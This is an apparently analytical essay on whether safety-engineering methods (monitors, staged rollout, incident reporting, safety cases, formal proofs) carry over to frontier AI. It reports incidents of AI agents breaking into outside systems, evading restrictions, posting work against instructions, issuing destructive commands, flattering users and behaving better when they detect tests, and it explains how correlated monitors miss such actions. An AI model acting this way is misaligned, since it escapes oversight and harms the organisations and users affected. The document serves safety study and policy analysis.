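| Incident reporting | Yes, if people can recover from the failure | Reports reveal problems that nobody predicted, but only after something has gone wrong |

### Limits on users and tools

A self-driving company can draw much of its operational design domain on a map. Risk management standards also call for a developer to begin by stating what its system is for and where the system ends. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this is difficult for frontier AI because one company may both build a model and sell services that use it, while its customers adapt the same model for other industries. There is no standard method for listing such a product's dependencies or deciding which company is responsible for each one.

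Developers and their customers can still limit what a model is able to do. For example, a company might let an AI agent read invoices and prepare payments, but require an employee to approve each transfer. Like the limiter on NASA's F-15, this rule holds even if the model makes a mistake nobody anticipated, because the payment system enforces it.

However, AI agents sometimes look for ways around their limits, which the F-15's network did not do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Engineers therefore have to test whether an AI system can get around its limits, and test again when a more capable model arrives.

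### Stopping safely

A chatbot's usual fallback is to refuse. Refusing can also do harm, for instance if someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack, but the developer can prepare a fixed message telling the person to call an ambulance. Such a fallback is much easier to check than a flight controller.

Stopping an agent is harder because it may be partway through a task. Suppose it is moving a hospital's appointments to a new computer system and deletes each old record after copying it. If a monitor stops the agent halfway, each system has half the appointments, and staff who look in only one will miss patients. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping all the old records until somebody has checked the new ones, but they can't take back an email that the recipient has already read.

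As in the Simplex architecture, the monitor has to intervene while recovery is still possible, which for an AI agent means before an irreversible action. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the company's system for halting research models also stops all output if it fails. That is a sensible default for research, where stopping rarely hurts anyone, but halting can take up to 35 seconds. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 70 more in that time, so the monitor has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

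A monitor that checks one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem with a model built to work by itself for long periods. Individual steps could look acceptable but together lead to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI's newer monitor checks the whole sequence, and can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

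Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so they may fail together. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000 and its monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in a million tasks. But if the monitor misses half of the harmful actions that this model tends to take, harm gets through once in 20,000 tasks, 50 times as often. Programs written by separate teams can also fail together.

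### Staged rollout and the next model

OpenAI's long-running model is also good evidence that staged rollout can work for frontier AI. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added the new monitor. When it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all of those they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had not seen any serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

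The replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with the old kinds in mind. The missed actions were also "low severity" partly by luck. One was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran.

Pausing access did not reverse everything either. The model had posted some of its work on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the method in their own work. The method was a harmless way to train a small language model in fewer steps. If the post had contained instructions for a weapon, OpenAI would have withdrawn it too late to keep them from others.

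Staging is also more reliable when each model closely resembles the one before. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI improves continuously, so developers can learn from today's system how to make the next one safe. The company once expected a sudden jump, and it initially held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. After giving outside developers access to later models for two years, OpenAI found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This supports learning from use, since OpenAI had focused on the wrong dangers when it relied on research alone.

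Critics reply that trial and error can work for years and then fail. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that important changes can occur between models, so that old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. John Wentworth (2022) accepts in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error works well in most technical fields, and thinks humanity will probably survive if it works for AI too. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on cases where it fails. These include a sudden jump in ability, a system that behaves well to deceive its developers, and slow harms like those of leaded petrol, which took decades to become clear.

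*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth's argument, explores whether developers could start with an AI that is more or less under control and carefully improve it until it fully accepts correction, but it still calls an attempt to build such a superintelligence reckless and likely to fail.

The long-running model provides some support for both sides. Staging exposed its faults while only a few people were using it, which is consistent with OpenAI's argument. But earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. Their good record therefore gave little warning of its behaviour, just as the miles a self-driving car covered before a major software update may show little about how it will drive afterwards. Staging is therefore most useful when developers treat a new model's record as starting almost from zero and keep the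 first stage small, even if the previous model caused no trouble.

### Changes that nobody can list

The FDA's change control plans work because a medical device has a fixed purpose and its maker can list the changes it intends to make. A frontier developer can do this for some repairs, such as changing the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. The developer can't do this for a new model, which may be better at chemistry, more persistent and worse at admitting mistakes, all at once. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

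A model's abilities can also grow while its weights stay the same. *Beyond Training* (Samar Ansari, 2026) describes how users and developers improve a model's performance by giving it tools, letting it reason for longer or asking it the same question many times. If a model solves a hard problem on 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Anyone who can recognise a correct answer then has a fairly capable system. A change control plan would therefore have to cover how much computing power people can use and which tools they can connect.

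Current rules rely on reassessment instead. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. This is closer to the UN's approach to car software than to the FDA's approach, because the UN certifies a manufacturer's process for managing updates. Reassessment suits a product whose changes nobody can predict, but it leaves regulators without an agreed test that the next version must pass.

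### Reports from other companies

Incident reporting carries over well because it doesn't require anyone to list a model's uses beforehand. If one company finds that its agents forget instructions during long tasks, other companies can test their own agents for the same fault. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points to civil aviation as an example, where reporting is mandatory and organisations exchange reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites research on voluntary reporting and airline accidents. Ansari also draws lessons from the monitoring of drug side effects.

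*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that the comparison with aviation is imperfect, since AI capabilities change quickly and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy. These differences are a stronger objection to copying aviation's approval process than to copying its incident reporting. A useful incident report needs an accurate account of what happened, which people can write before they agree on how to measure safety.

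Incident reports are more useful when readers know how often something could have gone wrong. For example, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate if a self-driving company reports crashes but not miles driven. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies established safety methods to the way AI companies use their own models. It identifies possible hazards but does not rank them, because the public record doesn't show how often such events happen. A company could estimate this better from its own incident history, the amount of activity it monitors and the number of cases its staff review. The paper recommends that regulators consider requiring companies to disclose operating figures regularly.

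Aviation also has independent investigators. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, where they can learn much more than from public documents. But OpenAI invited them, whereas an airline can't choose whether the NTSB investigates its crash.

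### Flattery and mass-casualty attacks

Whether a practice carries over depends heavily on the kind of failure. For example, flattery is common, fairly easy to see and mostly reversible, whereas help with a biological attack would be rare and easy to hide, and the deaths would be irreversible.

| Practice | Flattery of users | Help with a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Little use, because a model can flatter people on any subject | Useful, because a developer can keep detailed help for approved laboratories |
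| Runtime monitor with fallback | Some use, though one flattering answer may look harmless | Essential, and it must block the answer before the user sees it |
| Staged rollout | Works if staff read what early users write | Almost no use, because an attack may come long after the last stage |
| Change control plan | Useful for repeating the same flattery tests on each update | Useful for retesting safeguards, but not enough to show they are adequate |
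| Incident reporting | Works, because complaints arrive within days | Too late, except for near misses |

Suppose a new model flatters people noticeably in 1 per cent of conversations, and one in a thousand of those people complains. A release stage of a million conversations would produce about ten complaints, enough for staff to see a pattern if they read them. The developer can then restore the old version. Some harm will remain if the model has already encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine, but it will not encourage any new users to do so.

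Wentworth argues that training a model on people's approval removes the faults they notice and leaves those they overlook. He compares it to an executive rewarding programmers when fewer error messages appear. The programmers could earn the reward by removing the messages and leaving the errors. His argument fits the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings. If a developer trains a model until its testers no longer notice flattery, a subtler kind may remain. Developers therefore need some measures that they don't also use in training.

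OpenAI rejects learning from failures when the failure would be a biological attack. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says it is not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happens before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Besides its usual reviews and bans, the company trains models to withhold detailed help, blocks suspicious answers and may tell the police in the worst cases.

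Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said these safeguards needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In a longer quotation in Futurism, he added that neither 99 per cent nor even one in 100,000 would be enough. If 1,000 people each make 100 serious attempts to get such help, a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of those 100,000 attempts lets 1,000 through, and one that fails once in 100,000 still lets one through on average.

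The real number could be worse, because attackers choose their requests. A self-driving car's failure rate on ordinary streets predicts its rate on similar streets, but an attacker who finds one weakness in a model can use it repeatedly and tell others. In the evaluations that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time, while traditional safety engineering can set targets of one in a million for dangerous failures. They point out that the two figures can't be compared directly without knowing what harm a successful attempt would cause. For help with a mass-casualty attack, even a very low success rate could be too high.

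Developers can still learn something from near misses. Google DeepMind's early safety framework proposed keeping the number of incidents below a set level, but that goal makes little sense if one incident could kill thousands of people. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act. For example, suppose a model wrongly answers 100 dangerous requests in a month, a separate filter blocks 98 of the answers, and human reviewers find the other two. The company learns how often the model and the filter each fail, and it can strengthen both.

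But nobody has counted the answers that got past all three safeguards. If all three miss the same kind of answer, the record will look good until an attack. OpenAI also acknowledges that its assessments of what a model can do rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. Counting near misses is therefore a poor way to show that the safeguards are strong enough, though it is useful for improving them.

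### What has no close match

When Waymo repaired its school bus software, it could install the new version on every car in its fleet. A developer that lets people download a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern models in use and found that working commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. But anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

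A developer could offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights once the model has a record of use. But that record would come from a model with its safeguards in place, so it would show little about how a copy without them would behave. OpenAI accepts that anyone deciding whether to share weights should consider how a malicious user could modify the model. Developers should test a version with its safeguards removed and treat publication as irreversible.

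Defenders of publishing weights can answer that outsiders get to study the model, and that it may add little danger if similar ones are already available. Comparing the added risk with what already exists is reasonable for a single release, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 per cent, every developer can truthfully say that it added little, but the risk has grown to 2.6 times its original level.

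AI models also differ from self-driving cars in the risk that early use poses to outsiders. A self-driving company tests its car on a closed course before taking it onto public roads, so the earliest stage puts the fewest outsiders at risk. An AI company's employees may use a model before its safeguards are complete, and its testers may turn some safeguards down on purpose, as OpenAI's had before the break-in at Hugging Face. Van de Poel's conditions include telling the people affected by an experiment about it and letting them withdraw, but Hugging Face had neither notice nor a chance to withdraw beforehand. Controls on a capable agent therefore have to be in place before the first employee uses it. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes.

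Some models can detect a test and behave better during it, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for a brake or an engine.

### Does assurance need a defined use?

McDermid and colleagues distinguish downstream from upstream safety work. In downstream work, engineers examine a system in the setting where people will use it and trace how a fault there could hurt someone. In upstream work, developers examine the model itself without considering a particular product, for example by testing whether it can help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

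The argument for requiring a defined use is that the same mistake can be harmless in one use and fatal in another. A wrong water depth in a short story doesn't matter, but in a ship's voyage plan it could sink the ship. Traditional risk limits therefore refer to actual harm. In Britain's nuclear industry, for instance, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that frontier developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead. Reaching such a threshold shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

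People who favour transfer reasonably reply that many safety methods don't depend on a complete list of uses. OpenAI says its layers of safeguards draw on aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. A company can also limit an agent's permissions, keep an old version ready and report near misses without knowing every task its customers will attempt.

McDermid and colleagues think the two kinds of work can support each other. Suppose a shipping company adapts a language model to plan voyages, and the developer's tests show that the model sometimes loses track of instructions in long tasks. The shipping company's engineers can use HAZOP, an established method, to ask how each kind of deviation would affect a ship. The plan might leave out a sandbank, add a stop nobody requested, set too high a speed or use the chart for another harbour. The engineers can then use ordinary software to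 check every route against an official chart. McDermid and colleagues concede that researchers still have to work out how to turn general findings about a model into such questions, and that doing it all by hand would be too slow.

They would divide regulation in a similar way. A maritime agency would assess the voyage planner, while a national AI regulator would advise the specialist agencies and deal with dangers that span more than one agency's area, such as every transport booking system failing at once.

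The case for a defined use is strong for the voyage planner but weak for help with a biological attack. That harm depends on what the model can do and who is asking, whatever product the model is in, so upstream tests are the right way to look for it. McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Engineers analyse engine bursts separately because the damage can spread so far.

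Many uses have no downstream engineer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that frontier AI fits the basic definition of a safety-critical system only in some settings, but the developer of a general chatbot often doesn't know which setting it is being used in. Someone who asks the chatbot to plan a sailing trip may get the same wrong depth as the shipping company, but won't have the software that checks it against a chart.

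## What can replace verification when a single failure would be too many?

No substitute yet gives as much confidence as verification would, but high-hazard industries have methods that come closer than staged rollout and incident reporting. A rollout reveals a rare harm only if the harm happens during one of its stages, and an incident report usually comes after the harm. Nuclear operators cannot accept those limits, so they also use barriers that fail independently, study events that nearly became accidents, and have to convince a regulator in writing that their plant is safe. AI developers have begun to copy these methods, with mixed results.

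### Barriers that fail separately

The operators of most nuclear reactors can stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods or by pumping in water that contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. The pump can still work if a rod jams. If three barriers each fail once in 100 uses, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million uses. But if one in twenty of each barrier's failures has a cause that disables all three, such as a flood, they fail together about once in 2,000 uses. Nuclear engineers look hard for such shared causes, and put backup pumps in separate rooms so that one fire can't destroy them all.

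In an AI company, one shared cause is a decision to turn the safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident is better evidence that barriers were missing than that barriers don't work. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that the problem of controlling more capable agents remains unsolved.

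### Learning from accidents that didn't happen

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could be disastrous. The company did not pass the warning on to other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and part of the core melted.

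The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyses such precursors, events in which some of the barriers against an accident failed. Its engineers take those failures as given and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too, using data on pumps, valves and operators. Suppose a country's reactors have 20 precursors in 1,000 years of combined operation, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The estimated accident rate is

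20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002 a year,

or once in 50,000 years of operation. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 150,000 years without an accident to support the same figure from a clean record.

Anthropic did the first part of such an analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case only after coming across them in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else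 as serious.

Working out how close these events came to a catastrophe is much harder, because engineers would need to know how often the remaining barriers fail. Nobody has such figures for an AI monitor or for training meant to make a model stop. The reviewer in the final scan was also a Claude model, so it could have overlooked the same things as the models it was reviewing. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". AI companies can therefore use precursors to find weak barriers, but not yet to estimate the chance of a disaster.

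### Safety cases on paper

Britain introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. It extended them to offshore oil and gas in 1992, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to show that the installation is safe enough, and the regulator can refuse permission if the argument fails.

A poor safety case can be worse than none if people trust it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork, which engineers call "paper safety".

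Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They recommend safety cases for frontier AI because writing out the whole argument may help the developer or an outside reviewer notice a gap in it.

In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is a chance below one in ten million a year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No clean record could support that, because the 3/p rule would require 30 million years without such an event. The developer instead makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, testers check that the model lacks them, and the developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in tools and prompting. Buhl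 and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it would be good enough.

### Does the method transfer?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, worry that AI developers are leaving out the hardest part of engineering a critical system. They divide this work into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to writing the final safety case. They trace the 737 MAX crashes to the step of validating the requirements, which means checking that the requirements deal with every hazard. This check may have to be repeated when engineers add a safeguard. If they add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay, for example, they must then ask what happens if that system fails.

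Bloomfield and Rushby found almost none of this in the AI safety frameworks of 2024. Developers relied on red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and responded to failures by adjusting the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would instead add a separate guard that engineers can strongly assure, much as a Simplex flight controller has a monitor and a fallback.

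Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York proposed a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The developer's argument about how it trained and tested the model is one part of an argument about the whole system in its surroundings. That broader argument supports another, that the system's risks and benefits are ethically acceptable. Developers of frontier models must also address dangerous general abilities. Like other methods that need a defined use, this structure suits a ship's voyage planner better than a general chatbot.

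Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which criticises AI alignment researchers for borrowing the name and form of the safety case without doing the work that goes into one. The researchers' arguments mostly concern a finished model in which testers have found no dangerous behaviour. The paper counters that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the engines passed their tests. It also criticises a published sketch in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument that those results are sufficient.

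An AI developer could reply that engine designers know which decisions make a blade stronger, while nobody knows reliably which training choices make a model deceptive. This reply is fair for deception but weaker for biological weapons, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. A safety case should explain that choice and the risk that remains.

### One argument from claim to evidence

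Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. It concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The top claim is that the risk of a resulting catastrophe is low, and eight claims support it:

1. The models probably can't do much harm covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has a low expected cost.
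3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. The evidence is experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of how Anthropic trained these models, and alignment tests.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations also has a low expected cost.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some situations.
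6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects the model everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference from the alignment tests to the third claim. If that claim is false, the sixth offers only modest protection. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

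Several kinds of evidence don't help much more than one if the same problem affects them all. Suppose one in ten models trained in a certain way is misaligned, and two tests each pass every good model but miss a fifth of the misaligned ones. If the tests miss models independently, a model that passes both has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the same models fool both tests because they recognise that they are being tested, the second test adds nothing and the chance is about 2.2 per cent.

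### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Its reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, which is the first of the eight claims, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

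They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, even the public version describes a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

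A nuclear regulator could refuse to let a plant run if its safety case was inadequate, even if the regulator thought the plant was probably safe. METR has no such power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff, only has authority that Anthropic can revoke, and has close social ties to AI companies. Gyges is right about METR's authority. Anthropic could even have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. The argument about social ties is harder to reconcile with how critical the review was.

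Outsiders also have to take much of METR's work on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers much more access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. That may be a good commercial reason, but other experts can't check a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

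### When the models can do more

An inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause serious harm, gets weaker as models become more capable. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to low.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating AI research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In a METR article that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote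 that models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. A developer may therefore not know when a model has become capable enough to invalidate the argument that its risk is low.

After that point, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue that safeguards will contain the model, or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities. METR had less confidence in these parts of Anthropic's case. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or just better at those tests.

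### The case for going back to proof

Some researchers would rather make verification possible again. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on the idea.

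For the voyage planner, the world model could contain the chart, the tides and the ship's handling, and the specification could require two metres of water under the keel. The AI would propose a route. The ship would follow it only if the verifier could prove that the route met the requirement, so nobody would need to understand how the AI had chosen it.

But the proof would still hold if the chart were out of date and a wreck now lay on the route. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guaranteed safe AI covers only three of their eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a related objection that, for example, engineers could not prove a new molecule harmless without an accurate model of the human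 body, which nobody has. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most promising where people can describe the danger precisely.

### Proofs about code and proofs about models

The labor required used to be another strong objection to formal verification. Engineers spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* questions whether formal methods can cope with general-purpose AI when their practicality is in doubt even for modest software. The doubt about software is now much weaker. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs.

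A separate program checks every step of these proofs, so people can trust them without trusting Claude, but they still have to read what each proof establishes. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run only one sequence of instructions at a time. A program that never crashes this way could still give wrong answers.

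These proofs are about existing software libraries and don't show how Claude or any other model will behave. Neither would proofs about code that a model had written. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved some properties of small neural networks in an experimental system that helps drones avoid collisions. One proof showed that a network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network had only 300 neurons and five inputs, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could write that requirement as a formula.

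A frontier model is far larger, but the more serious problem is that there is no formula to check it against. Its input can be any text, and nobody can define mathematically which answers would help someone carry out a biological attack, so an engineer with unlimited computing power would still not know what to prove.

Code proofs can nevertheless make a model less dangerous. Engineers can use them to strengthen the software that confines an agent or checks its payments, and secure libraries leave fewer flaws for human or AI attackers to exploit. But the protection a proof provides depends on how people configure the confining software. In Anthropic's four incidents, the fault was in the configuration, which a proof about the code alone would not have revealed.

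### Not building it

If nobody can make an adequate case that a system is safe, its developer can only withhold it or stop development before it becomes that capable. To prevent biological or cyber misuse, a developer may be able to remove one ability and keep the rest. To prevent loss of control, limits have to apply to training and internal use as well as release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

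Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban on building superintelligent AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An anniversary article of the same name (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts the escapes and break-ins of the following year. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

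Others want to slow down without stopping. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some training to improve safety. But a company can reverse such a decision. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that its current safety policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Flexibility is useful while the evidence is changing quickly, but it also lets the company decide what to do when its own safety case falls short.

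Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into controlling agents and into defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks. They note that the misbehaving agents of 2026 attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm, and were bad at hiding what they had done. If misbehaviour continues to be noticed this early, society will have time to respond to each new danger. It would not have that time if a model hid its behaviour well or gave a single person the help needed for a biological attack.
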